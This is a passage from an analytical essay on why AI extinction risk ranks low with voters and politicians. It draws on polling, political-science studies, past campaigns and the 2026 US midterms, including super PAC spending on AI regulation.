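100 ÷ 1.03²⁰ × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 11

Waiting alone reduces the law's value from 100 to 55, and doubt and distrust together remove 80% of what is left. A perfectly patient voter with the same doubts would value the law at 20.

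A fairly patient voter with little faith in government can look extremely short-sighted to an observer who sees only the final 11. Impatience alone would produce the same result at a discount rate of nearly 12% a year.

The example also suggests that news of faster progress may change votes less than campaigners hope. If superintelligence is 5 years away instead of 20, the law is worth about 17 to this voter. Raising confidence in the government from 40% to 80% would do more, bringing the value to 22 even with the date still 20 years away. Impatience matters much more over longer periods. Over 100 years, a 3% discount rate alone reduces 100 to about 5, so it could have a large effect on voters who expect extinction in a distant century.

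These numbers are invented, and few voters make such calculations. If they did, extinction would probably still come first. The discounts make the benefit about nine times smaller, but extinction is surely more than nine times worse than a bout of inflation. Voters who already think extinction is likely should also have little doubt that the problem is real. Something other than these discounts must therefore keep AI low on their lists.

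### Picturing a rare catastrophe

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls the neglect of rare, extreme risks the "tragedy of the uncommons". Unlike the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource they use every day, it involves dangers so unusual that people never get the experience that would teach them to act. Wiener gives three reasons for the neglect: people can't recall an example, they become numb to very large losses, and the threat of punishment fails because a big enough catastrophe leaves nobody to impose it.

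People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of an example, so events can seem less likely when examples are hard to recall. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. Hurricane Katrina, for instance, seems to have made Californians' own flood risk easier to imagine. In January 2005, experts described the risk in the state's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Katrina struck New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of Californian voters approved a $4.1 billion bond for flood control, and the official ballot argument for it mentioned Katrina. The measure also won in Los Angeles and Orange counties, where few people would benefit directly.

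The effect may not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. Healy and Malhotra read this as fading attention, but the surveys asked different questions, and only the first let people name two priorities. Some of the repairs had presumably also been finished by mid-2008.

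Living through a disaster does not seem to change what policy people want. Bechtel and Mannino found no consistent link between preparedness preferences and past disasters, whether measured by people's own reports or by county records of damage and injuries. A disaster may instead make an issue a higher priority for a while without changing how people want it handled. That would fit The Argument's poll, in which people are already alarmed but rank the issue low.

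The magazine's director of political data, Lakshya Jain, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs similarly argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters who don't see AI's effects in their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two that The Argument describes as most exposed to AI. This supports their view that experience matters, though the result concerns jobs rather than superintelligence. The only vivid examples of superintelligence come from films, which may also make the danger feel like fiction.

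Numbness to large numbers could explain why the size of the possible loss doesn't lead voters to give distant technology more weight. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay to save migrating birds from ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People seemed to base their answers on the image of a dying bird, with little regard for how many there were.

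Voters may also give little weight to the long-term consequences of human extinction. In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare three futures: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most saw a bigger difference between the first two than between the last two. More people judged extinction uniquely bad when asked to consider the long-term consequences, which suggests that people don't usually think about them unprompted.

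Barnfield's results limit this explanation. His respondents strongly preferred policies that would save 100,000 lives to policies that would save a few hundred. However, they could compare the numbers side by side, which makes size much easier to judge. A voter who weighs extinction against the price of groceries has no common scale for comparing them.

### Whether a vote would change anything

Voters who think extinction is likely may also see no point in voting on it. They might think no government can stop AI, or that governments could but there is no difference between the candidates. The small chance that one vote will decide an election can't explain why AI ranks below inflation, because it applies equally to votes about either issue.

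The evidence for either fatalism or indifference between the parties is indirect. A large majority of Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, which is hard to reconcile with complete fatalism. People don't usually demand that the government do something they consider impossible, although some may want it to try anyway. Indifference fits better with the polling that one of Herd's readers cited, in which about half saw no difference between the parties on AI or didn't care.

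The worked example shows how much this could matter. The voter gave the government a 40% chance of delivering. Suppose that is the chance under one candidate, and 35% is the chance under the other. The vote can then affect only the 5-point difference:

100 ÷ 1.03²⁰ × 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 1.4

A law worth 11 to this voter gives a reason worth only 1.4 to choose one candidate over the other. If the law were equally likely to pass under either candidate, that reason would disappear, as in the weighted distance model. Even someone frightened of extinction would then be sensible to leave AI out of their top two issues. In this respect, low salience could be due to the parties as much as the voters.

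### From floods and pensions to superintelligence

The evidence suggests that when policies impose costs now and bring benefits later, voters' doubt that the benefits will arrive matters more than their impatience. Delay has small effects in most of the experiments, and people accept a longer wait when the benefit is large or they expect to receive it. Distrust of government probably adds to the doubt in the United States, though the Finnish results make it risky to generalise.

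Doubt will probably matter even more for superintelligence. Floods recur, and engineers can estimate what a levee will prevent. Social Security's shortfall depends mainly on births, retirements and taxes, and most respondents could expect to draw a pension themselves. Experts disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be, when it might arrive and what would prevent harm. Nobody can give voters a figure like the $93 billion that preparation might have saved in Katrina. The Army Corps of Engineers reassured people about bridges because it has built many of them, but no agency has experience controlling machines more capable than its staff.

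Public support for disaster prevention may not carry over as well to AI. Everyone in the disaster surveys knew what a flood or a pandemic was, and knew that another would come. Paying for protection against something that has never happened is a bigger step, especially if it means giving up benefits such as faster medical research. These studies are therefore a poor guide to how large the effects would be for AI, though they are probably informative about the direction.

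Doubt is a weaker explanation for the quarter of voters in The Argument's poll who already think extinction likely, though many may hold that belief too loosely for it to affect anything. Better explanations are that they have felt no effect of the danger and see little choice between the candidates. Both conditions could change quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion. Overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights nationally, was unpopular in advance, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court did it. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's potential as an election issue, because the parties had fought over abortion for decades and voters knew which side each was on. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make voters take AI seriously.

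## Why politicians have left the subject alone

Voters can choose between candidates on superintelligence only if some candidate takes a position that others reject, and until 2026 hardly any did. Ignorance explains part of this, since politicians are no better able than other people to judge claims about machines that don't exist yet. But even a politician convinced of the danger would have had electoral reasons to talk about something else.

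### What a politician stands to gain

Suppose a senator has to vote on a bill that would stop AI companies from training a more powerful model until they show a regulator that they can control their previous one.

The costs would start at once. Companies would delay products, investors would lose money, and builders would lose work on cancelled data centres. All of them would know who had voted for the bill. The benefits might not come until the senator had left office, and would depend on later governments enforcing the law. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, describe how politicians have little chance to claim credit for benefits that appear later but still risk blame for the costs now.

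Success would also be hard to see. If the law prevented a disaster, voters would notice only that nothing had happened, which is what they would notice if there had never been any danger. Fear of blame could push the other way. Say, with invented numbers, that voting for the bill costs the senator 2 points of the vote, that being blamed for an AI disaster would cost 10, and that the bill would certainly prevent one. The bill then helps the senator's re-election only if the chance of a disaster before polling day is above 20%. Extinction provides no such incentive at all, because nobody would be left to vote. (Senators also want to stay alive, but that reason for acting has nothing to do with elections.)

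The people whom the law would burden are organised. Cronert and Nyman (2023), in *Do voters' biases impede future‐oriented policy‐making?*, list opposition from such groups, especially industries, as one of three causes that scholars usually give for short-sighted policy, along with voters' biases and uncertainty about whether the benefits will arrive. AI companies can hire lobbyists and fund super PACs, while people who haven't been born can't vote, donate or object. But if superintelligence is only a few years away, most of its potential victims are alive and able to vote, so the absence of future generations can't fully explain why politicians have left the subject alone.

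Finally, voters don't trust either major American party more than the other on this issue. A Democrat who spends a minute of a debate on superintelligence has a minute less for health care, where voters already tend to trust Democrats. And if the subject proves popular, a Republican opponent can quickly adopt the same position.

### What politicians believe about voters

These incentives work only if politicians think voters are short-sighted. Sheffer and colleagues tested whether that belief goes with short-sighted decisions. In annual surveys from 2020 to 2022, they put an imaginary choice to elected local politicians in Canada and collected 2,456 answers. A busy bridge is in very poor repair, and the council must vote for one of two plans:

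- Plan A is a set of emergency repairs that would keep the bridge open for another 10 years.
- Plan B is a bigger bridge that would last at least 60 years, but would take five years to build and disrupt traffic throughout.

Plan B, like the senator's bill, has costs before the next election and benefits after it.

A majority chose the new bridge every year. In 2021 the researchers rewrote the question to stress longer commutes, serious congestion and frustrated residents, and support for the new bridge fell by about 12 percentage points. They attribute the fall to the greater short-term disruption. However, the new question also cut the time needed for the alternative, a repair, from four months to ten weeks, which may explain some of the fall.

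In 2022 they asked the politicians whether voters focus on the short term or the long term, on a scale from 0 to 10. Of the politicians, 48% answered on the short-term side, 35% on the long-term side and 17% in the middle. Those who thought voters focus on the short term were 16 points less likely to choose the new bridge than those who thought voters focus on the long term. The published estimates imply that, under the harsher wording, about 52% of politicians at the short-term end of the scale would choose the new bridge, compared with about 68% at the long-term end.

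Politicians who thought voters were impatient were more likely to make short-sighted choices, but even among the most pessimistic, about half took the long view. The result is only a correlation. Councillors who like long-term projects may assume that voters like them too, and the study did not test whether changing councillors' beliefs about voters would change their choices.

Sheffer and colleagues suggest that politicians who think voters are patient also react less to short-term costs. The harsher wording lowered support for the new bridge by 13 points among politicians who thought voters were short-sighted and by 8 points among those who didn't. That difference is well within the margin of error, so it only weakly supports the idea.

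The nearness of the next election made no detectable difference, which fits poorly with the usual account of short-termism. One possible reason is that Canadian local politicians nearly always win re-election if they stand, so they may have little to fear. Election pressure may also begin only in the last few months or weeks, and the study could have missed this because it measured the time to an election in years.

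Swedish evidence is even less favourable to the usual account. Cronert and Nyman surveyed 3,925 members of local councils in the winter of 2020–21, using environmentally friendly investments as their main example. Most thought that a competitive election encourages public investment, and spending records show that councils did invest more in years when competition was strong. A likely reason is that voters can see a bridge or a park as soon as building starts, and the work creates local jobs. Voters would see nothing comparable if a policy kept an AI system from being built.

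The Swedish politicians were less willing to fund an investment by taking something away, for example through higher taxes, than by giving up money they would otherwise have gained. If this applies to AI, a limit on superintelligence would be easier to pass early, while people would only be giving up benefits they have never had. It would be harder to pass once jobs, pensions and public services depended on the next model.

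Politicians can also be wrong about voters. In many democracies, they are more likely than citizens to think voters are short-sighted, although the evidence in the last section suggests that voters are only modestly impatient. On climate change, elected officials may underestimate how many of their constituents want action, and Pereira (2025) notes that this can lead busy legislators to put other issues first. A politician could also underestimate how many voters want action on AI and still be right that few will base their vote on it.

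### Why outsiders go first

The political scientists Catherine De Vries and Sara Hobolt explain why the first to raise a new issue is usually someone with little to lose. A large party has won its position on the existing issues, and a new issue might split its members, drive away some of its voters or annoy its coalition partners. A party that has never governed risks much less, and could win voters whom nobody else is courting.

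Hobolt and de Vries (2015), in *Issue entrepreneurship and multiparty competition*, tested this with the parties of 14 West European countries from 1984 to 2006. Their issue was European integration, which the large parties mostly supported and preferred not to discuss. They scored each party by multiplying two numbers:

issue entrepreneurship = importance of the issue to the party (1 to 5) × how much more hostile to integration it was than the average party

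A party 2 points more hostile to Europe than average scored 10 if Europe was its most important issue, but only 2 if it never mentioned Europe. Hobolt and de Vries expected high scores from parties that had never been in government, had just lost votes or stood far from the centre on economic questions, and the results strongly supported this. These parties raised the issue only if they were united on it and their position was likely to win votes. De Vries and Hobolt (2012) found in *When dimensions collide* that parties that used this strategy also tended to do better in elections.

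Campaigning on a new issue works best when rivals can't copy it. De Vries and Hobolt (2020) explain in *Challenger Parties and Populism* that a large party can easily absorb an issue that fits the usual contest between left and right. If the issue would split the large party, a challenger can keep it and build a loyal following before anyone else moves. Even so, they think the vast majority of challengers fail, like most start-up companies.

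AI seems to divide both American parties internally, at least over data centres. Josh Hawley disagrees with Donald Trump about them, and John Fetterman disagrees with Bernie Sanders. These divisions give the leaders of both parties a reason to avoid the issue, apart from any doubt about the technology.

The theory mainly describes countries where a party can win seats with a small share of the vote, which American elections rarely allow. An outsider in the United States can start a third party, which will almost certainly lose, or enter a major party's primary.

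### Istvan and Yang

People who expected a singularity were discussing how to vote by 2012, when the piece *How Should a Singulatarian Vote?* appeared. Two years later the futurist Zoltan Istvan founded the Transhumanist Party, which wanted to put science, health and technology at the centre of American politics. He ran for president as its candidate in 2016.

Istvan's platform had 20 points. In the third, he called for policies against existential risk and named AI alongside plagues, asteroids, climate change and nuclear war. In another, he proposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to every American, because he expected robots and software to take most jobs within 30 years. He also wanted the government to classify ageing as a disease and to prepare for the rights of conscious robots.

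Zoltan Istvan, the Transhumanist candidate for US president in 2016, toured the country in an "Immortality Bus" and got a lot of press coverage, but won no electoral votes. In Engadget's *What the Transhumanist candidate learned from the election*, he says he ran to spread the message, not to win. Wealthy sympathisers gave him little because they wanted to see how he did first. He thought it would take 20 years to establish a party.

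In the same interview, Istvan gave AI a 50/50 chance of being beneficial and said he would never endorse turning on a machine smarter than people, at least until people understood it better. Few politicians have taken a stronger position since. But AI was a small part of his campaign, which was mainly about life extension, and he hoped to become "a complete digital consciousness". Hobolt and de Vries would expect an outsider like Istvan to raise a neglected issue, but he didn't meet their other condition, a position close to the average voter's.

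Istvan then tried the established parties. In 2018 he ran for governor of California as a Libertarian and received about 0.2% of the primary vote. In 2020 he entered the Republican presidential primaries and got on the ballot in five states, including New Hampshire, where he won 45 votes. Communications of the ACM quotes Andrew Smith, a New Hampshire pollster, as saying that such candidates had essentially no impact on the race. Istvan said he was aiming for 2028 or 2032. He hoped his ideas would catch on slowly, as had those of Bernie Sanders, who by 2026 was sponsoring a bill to halt new AI data centres.

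Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who had never held office, did much better in the Democratic race. He argued that automation had already destroyed millions of manufacturing jobs and would soon reach truck drivers and shop workers, and he proposed paying every American adult $1,000 a month. This platform got him into the televised debates, but he won only about 8,300 votes, or 3%, in New Hampshire and withdrew that night without winning a delegate.

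Weeks later, Congress sent most adults a payment of up to $1,200 in response to the pandemic, so it is hard to give Yang much credit for it. His campaign suggests that a warning about jobs can reach far more voters than one about the singularity, though he was also a more conventional candidate than Istvan. It is poor evidence of voters' views on superintelligence, because they could support his payments without having any view on it.

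### The campaigns of 2023 and 2024

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the major parties could no longer treat AI as a fringe subject, but they still said little about it.

In New Zealand's 2023 campaign, the two main party leaders' answers on AI gave voters who feared it almost no basis for choosing between them. When they were asked in a debate whether AI was a threat to humanity, Labour's Chris Hipkins said "potentially", and National's Christopher Luxon said there were good and bad parts. On a tax on AI to support workers who lose their jobs, Hipkins was "not sure how to do that", and Luxon thought the country was a long way from needing it.

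The manifestos were hardly more informative. Lensen (2023), in *Why ignoring the threat of AI puts everyone at risk*, found two mentions of AI in Labour's 74 pages and an unexplained promise of a "just transition" for affected workers. National promised a technology minister to ensure AI was used "safely and ethically". The Greens had principles for digital technology but nothing specific on AI. Lensen, who lectures on AI in Wellington, thought the relative silence should concern everyone, and cited a survey in which 63% of New Zealanders were nervous about AI. But being nervous about AI does not mean voting on it, and the parties may have judged correctly that the issue would move few votes.

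In Britain the following year, the journalist Sean Thomas's *AI will change everything* compared the general election to one held on the eve of a war that no candidate would mention. Thomas was especially puzzled that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had hosted an international summit on AI at Bletchley Park but said nothing about it in the campaign.

The British Labour Party was a partial exception. Its manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", which is closer to the question of superintelligence than anything in the New Zealand manifestos. Labour won, but according to Hansen, in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, it soon abandoned the pledge for something much weaker. A government can drop a promise more easily when few people voted for it because of that promise.

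AI was no more prominent in that autumn's US presidential election, where McGuire judged AI policy a "total nonfactor". The Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which among other things required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. But neither candidate made much of this difference between the parties. In her debate with Trump, Kamala Harris mentioned AI as a race that America had to win.

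Lensen and Thomas mostly complained that politicians were silent on jobs and other social effects. Lensen wanted stronger privacy law, police who could investigate deepfakes, and rules on which decisions the government may automate. Thomas mentioned danger to humanity but spent most of the column on universities, film-making and office work. A party could have satisfied either of them without taking a position on superintelligence.

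Thomas's predictions also help explain why politicians waited. He quoted a forecast that half of all jobs would disappear within three years, and nothing close to that had happened by late 2026. His expectation of PhD-level AI within two or three years has held up much better. A minister who heard both predictions in 2024 had no easy way to tell which to believe.

### Congressional staff in 2026

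In the spring of 2026, the people who advise members of Congress still didn't expect AI to matter much at the polls. Punchbowl News asked senior staff to pick the three issues that would be most important to Americans' votes in November:

| Issue | Democratic staff | Republican staff | All staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation and living costs | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| The economy | 68% | 80% | 74% |
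| Health care | 55% | 20% | 37% |
| Energy | 8% | 19% | 14% |
| AI and data centres | 7% | 5% | 6% |

These surveys are small. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) had 85 respondents, so 6% is about five people. The answer also combines AI with data centres, so the share who were thinking of superintelligence was probably lower.

The staff seem to have judged voters' interest fairly well. Soon afterwards, only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their top two issues. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that voters most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about the economy, by a wide margin. These polls would mostly have confirmed the staff's advice. Better polls might have been enough to change it if staff had been underestimating voters' interest, as officials may do with climate change.

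The survey, though, ran from April 6 to 24, according to Punchbowl News' *Democratic Hill aides*. It came before the export controls on Anthropic's models in June and the industry's public warnings in September, so it can't show what the same people thought by polling day.

### Burnham's call for human control

The largest change in 2026 came from Andy Burnham, who was not facing an election. In early July, when he was about to become Britain's prime minister, Naughton (2026) wrote in *The six principles of AI* that if Burnham had done much thinking about AI, "he's been keeping it to himself". One of Burnham's first steps in office was to set up an AI taskforce, but its job was to improve public services and help the economy grow (UK government, *AI to power change at the heart of government*).

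By September Burnham was telling the United Nations that governments must heed the industry's warnings of existential risk, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. On November 30 he went further and told a committee of MPs that the world was at a "tipping point". WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that he gave two reasons. The government's AI Security Institute believed, though it was not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The prospect of AI that builds better AI without human involvement had also "come a lot closer in recent months". He was talking about superintelligence, or something near it, rather than jobs or electricity bills.

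Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

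He hopes to have the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

Burnham's position avoids most of the disincentives the imaginary senator faced. Britain doesn't have to hold a general election until the summer of 2029, so he could claim credit for a signed agreement while still in office, even if its effect on safety took decades to appear. Much of the cost would fall on American and Chinese companies, whose workers mostly can't vote in Britain. Few voters anywhere are likely to object to human control.

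That popularity also limits the statement's effect in an election. Burnham has given the subject more attention without taking a position that his main rivals would have to reject. Ed Davey, leader of the smaller Liberal Democrats, has come closer to taking one. In September he planned to call for a global treaty to pause superintelligent AI and an international agency to stop reckless development, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. Davey has less to lose than a prime minister, though he is not a complete outsider, since his party served in a coalition government from 2010 to 2015.

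Burnham's commitments at home are more cautious than his language. In September Britain did not sign a declaration, backed by more than 20 countries, calling for compulsory tests of the most advanced models before release. Officials have threatened AI companies with a law on transparency, but the November announcement asked them to be open and offered them independent evaluations. It did not include the bill to regulate the most powerful models that Labour had promised in 2024. The £500 million in the latest Budget for testing AI and strengthening cyber-defences is a firmer commitment, though part of it is for dealing with attacks that are already happening.

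President Trump has moved the other way. Hours before Burnham's UN speech, he told the same assembly that the United States would "only encourage super intelligence" and rejected any global scheme to control it. The two leaders disagree about superintelligence more openly than any of the main candidates did in 2023 or 2024, but they lead different countries, so no voter will have to choose between them.

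## What the 2026 US elections showed

By the time Americans voted on November 3, 2026, AI had become part of everyday politics. Polls differed widely on how much it mattered to voters. In one, AI drove the votes of 1% of them, while in another, 56% considered data centres a crucial or major factor. Democrats won in a landslide, taking at least 253 seats in the House and 54 in the Senate by November 6, according to *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts* (Mesa, 2026). Many Democrats had campaigned against data centres or the AI industry, but their wins are weak evidence that the issue helped, because the party did well overall.

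### From 1% to 56%

Some surveys made voters choose a single issue. In July, Pew Research Center asked 2,779 registered voters, in an open question, what they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to discuss. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) lists every answer that reached 4%, and AI is not among them. In October, NBC News asked for the most important issue facing the country, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) discusses the result. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, and *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) describes the survey.

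Other surveys had voters rate issues one at a time. Pew Research Center (2026) did this with 16 issues in October. The television networks' exit poll asked how much data centres had mattered to people's vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin give the figures NBC published in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, July | The one issue candidates should talk about (open question) | AI under 4% |
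| NBC, October | Most important issue facing the country | AI data centres 3% |
| Pew, October | How important each of 16 issues is to your vote | AI "very important" to 44% |
| Exit poll, October 19 to November 3 | How much a factor mattered in your vote | AI data centres "crucial" to 23%, "major" for another 33% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote | AI 1% |

As usual, AI scored lower when voters had to choose between issues than when they could rate each one separately. In Pew's October survey, 44% of voters called AI very important, which placed it 11th of 16 issues, well behind the economy at 84%. The shares for all 16 issues add up to 823%, so the average voter called about eight of them very important, and AI received about 5% of all the "very important" ratings. That is close to its score when voters can pick only one or two issues, such as the 6% in The Argument's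 poll. The surveys therefore contradict each other much less than the headlines suggest.

Among supporters of Democratic candidates, 54% called AI very important, compared with 34% of supporters of Republican candidates. Part of that gap may be because Democratic supporters called more issues very important in general, an average of about nine of the 16, compared with about seven for Republican supporters.

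"Crucial" is a stronger word than "very important", which may be why the exit poll's top category has a smaller share than Pew's. The combined 56% is well below the nearly nine in ten voters who called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. CBS News (2026) found about the same share for government corruption as for the cost of living. Roughly a third of voters called the Iran war crucial.

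The exit poll also asked voters to pick the country's top issue from a list, but AI was not among the options, which were the economy, the state of democracy, crime, foreign policy, health care and immigration.

### One exit poll, and what it asked

CNN, CBS and NBC all published exit-poll results on the subject, but these do not confirm one another because they come from a single survey, which the research company SSRS ran for a group of news organisations. A year earlier, CBS News listed the group's members as ABC, the Associated Press, CBS, CNN, Fox News and NBC. Mesa puts the size of the 2026 survey at about 79,500 people, so chance error is tiny, but the survey's wording is a problem.

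SSRS asked about "AI data centers", a phrase that appears in both CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) and CNN's account of its final figures, *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026), which Scripps News also carried. A voter furious about a local data centre's water use would answer "crucial", and so might one who wants to stop superintelligence and sees data centres as the place to do it. But someone who fears superintelligence and has no view on data centres could honestly answer that they were not a factor. The 23% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many people voted with superintelligence in mind.

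The exit poll included a question about AI itself, but didn't ask voters how much AI influenced their vote. Two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Pew's and Cygnal's questions mentioned AI but not data centres, and no survey in the table had a question about superintelligence.

### Cause in a landslide year

Voters who called AI data centres crucial probably leaned Democratic. Edwards-Levy reports that fewer than three in ten Democratic House voters did so. If the figure was 28% and Democrats won 54% of the vote, Democrats who called the issue crucial would be about 15% of all voters, or two-thirds of the 23% who called it crucial.

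That pattern could have arisen even if data centres won the Democrats no votes. A lifelong Democrat who heard the party's candidates attack data centres all autumn might well call the issue crucial afterwards. Higher electricity prices could also have turned people against both data centres and the party in power.

Survey researchers writing for Talking Points Memo tried to separate some of these explanations by questioning 1,000 American adults in August. Opponents of local data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%, and a link remained after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. This is better evidence than the raw exit poll, but it can't show whether the opposition or the preference came first, because people sometimes adopt the opinions of a candidate they already like. Interviewing the same voters several times during the year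 would have been a better test.

Opposition to Donald Trump is a very strong rival explanation for the result. In the exit poll, 44% of voters said they had cast their House ballot to oppose him, and CBS News (2026) calls the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, told Nazzaro and Frazin that calling it an AI or data centre election was "wish-casting". His group advocates for the technology industry, but the exit poll gives his view considerable support.

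Republican voters are the clearest example of how people can hold an opinion without it changing their vote. CBS News found that most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, but that they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. In Pew's October survey, 44% of Republican supporters disliked leaders who backed building data centres nearby, 14% liked them, and 42% didn't mind either way.

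The results were very different in direct votes on data centres, where opponents of development won 40 of 41 local measures, by Mills's count. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes. Voters can reject a data centre in a local measure and still support any candidate, so they don't have to weigh the issue against others. The results therefore show which side people take, but not how much the issue matters to them.

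### Who spent what

Three groups of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light national rules, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules. Its committee Public First Action had raised $80 million by late September, half of it from the AI company Anthropic, according to Scripps News (2026). Guardrails Alliance, which has labour backing, started in June to oppose candidates the industry supports.

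News reports give very different totals for AI-linked political committees because the reports count different things. Leading the Future announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025, and later said that donors had committed $140 million. It had raised $125 million by late September. NDTV Profit reports that it spent at least $54 million on the midterms. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives $27.4 million, but only for primaries. The Intercept's figure of $50.7 million is also only for primaries and combines the two largest networks.

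| Group | Spending | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates elected, with two races uncalled at the time |
| Public First | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 candidates elected |
| Guardrails Alliance | More than $1 million against two candidates and $300,000 for a third | Both opponents lost and the third won |

One of Leading the Future's two uncalled races was the Mississippi Senate race, where it backed the Republican Cindy Hyde-Smith. Edwards-Levy refers to the Democrat Scott Colom as senator-elect, so Hyde-Smith lost.

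These were large sums for single-issue groups, but others spent far more. The cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million to political causes over the cycle, mainly to Republicans. Some of that money went to Leading the Future, so adding their total to that group's would count it twice.

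### What a win rate measures

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time and Public First's won 59%, but the comparison is almost meaningless because many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats.

Suppose, with invented odds, that 40 of the group's 48 candidates each had a 98% chance of winning and the other eight had even chances. The group could then expect about 43 winners if its money had no effect, two more than it had when NDTV Profit counted. Public First's record is just as hard to interpret. Some of its 17 candidates were also safe, and even if all of them had faced even odds, chance alone would have produced ten or more winners nearly a third of the time.

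Spending in primaries is a better test, because the primary usually decides who represents a safe district. Leading the Future concentrated on primaries for this reason, and because it expected its money to do more for little-known candidates. In North Carolina, Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly beat a progressive challenger with the help of more than $1.6 million from a Public First committee. The money may have saved her, but we can't know whether she would have won without it. Miller and colleagues report that after the primaries, both networks largely stopped backing candidates directly in most general elections.

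Donating to a safe candidate can still help the industry, because a senator who was always going to win may take a donor's call. The industry also needs fewer allies to block a law than its critics need to pass one. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out that regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Even after their landslide, Democrats would need some Republican votes to reach 60.

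Candidates who benefit from Leading the Future's spending may not side with its funders on AI. The group spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming Republican governor of Florida, who then supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main beneficiaries of its spending, called for federal "guardrails" and said that AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids".

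After the network helped defeat Alex Bores, OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman, who had already given $25 million, dropped plans to give another $25 million. The investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not donate again. An industry group that voters dislike can therefore help win a race with its advertisements and lose support as a result.

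### Three authors of AI laws

Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel had all written or championed state AI laws before they ran for Congress.

Bores, who sponsored New York's AI law, lost the Democratic primary for a seat in upper Manhattan in June. The law requires companies that build the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future's network spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. The race is therefore poor evidence that the industry can buy a seat, although Miller and colleagues describe him as buried by the industry's money.

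It is also discouraging for those who expect primaries to reward caution about AI. Primaries can do that only if the candidates differ on the issue, and a Democrat who wanted AI regulation had little reason to pick Bores over a rival who also favoured it.

Wiener won in California. He wrote both the AI safety bill that Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 and the weaker one that Newsom signed a year later. The second bill covers catastrophic risks, including a model that escapes its developer's control, so it comes closer to addressing superintelligence than most AI laws do. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him. But San Francisco would have sent a Democrat to Congress anyway, so his win isn't evidence that a record of writing AI safety bills attracts voters across party lines.

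Rutinel is the best example of a candidate who put AI regulation at the centre of a campaign and won a competitive seat. The winning margin in Colorado's 8th district was less than one percentage point in both 2022 and 2024. The law he championed, as passed in 2024, mainly deals with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. His victory is therefore evidence for campaigning on AI's present effects, though the national swing to Democrats may have been enough to elect him.

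Neither NDTV Profit nor Miller and colleagues report that any of the three campaigned on superintelligence. It may have come up at local events that national reporters didn't cover, but if it had been a main theme, accounts of the fight between the super PACs would probably have mentioned it, particularly for Bores and Wiener, whose laws come closest to the subject.

### The South Carolina Senate seat

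Republican senator Darline Graham of South Carolina lost her seat to Annie Andrews in 2026, two years after Trump won the state by 18 points. Leading the Future and its allies spent more than $4.1 million trying to keep her in office, according to NDTV Profit. Miller and colleagues put the figure at $4.8 million, which includes spending by Building the Future, a new and closely linked super PAC.

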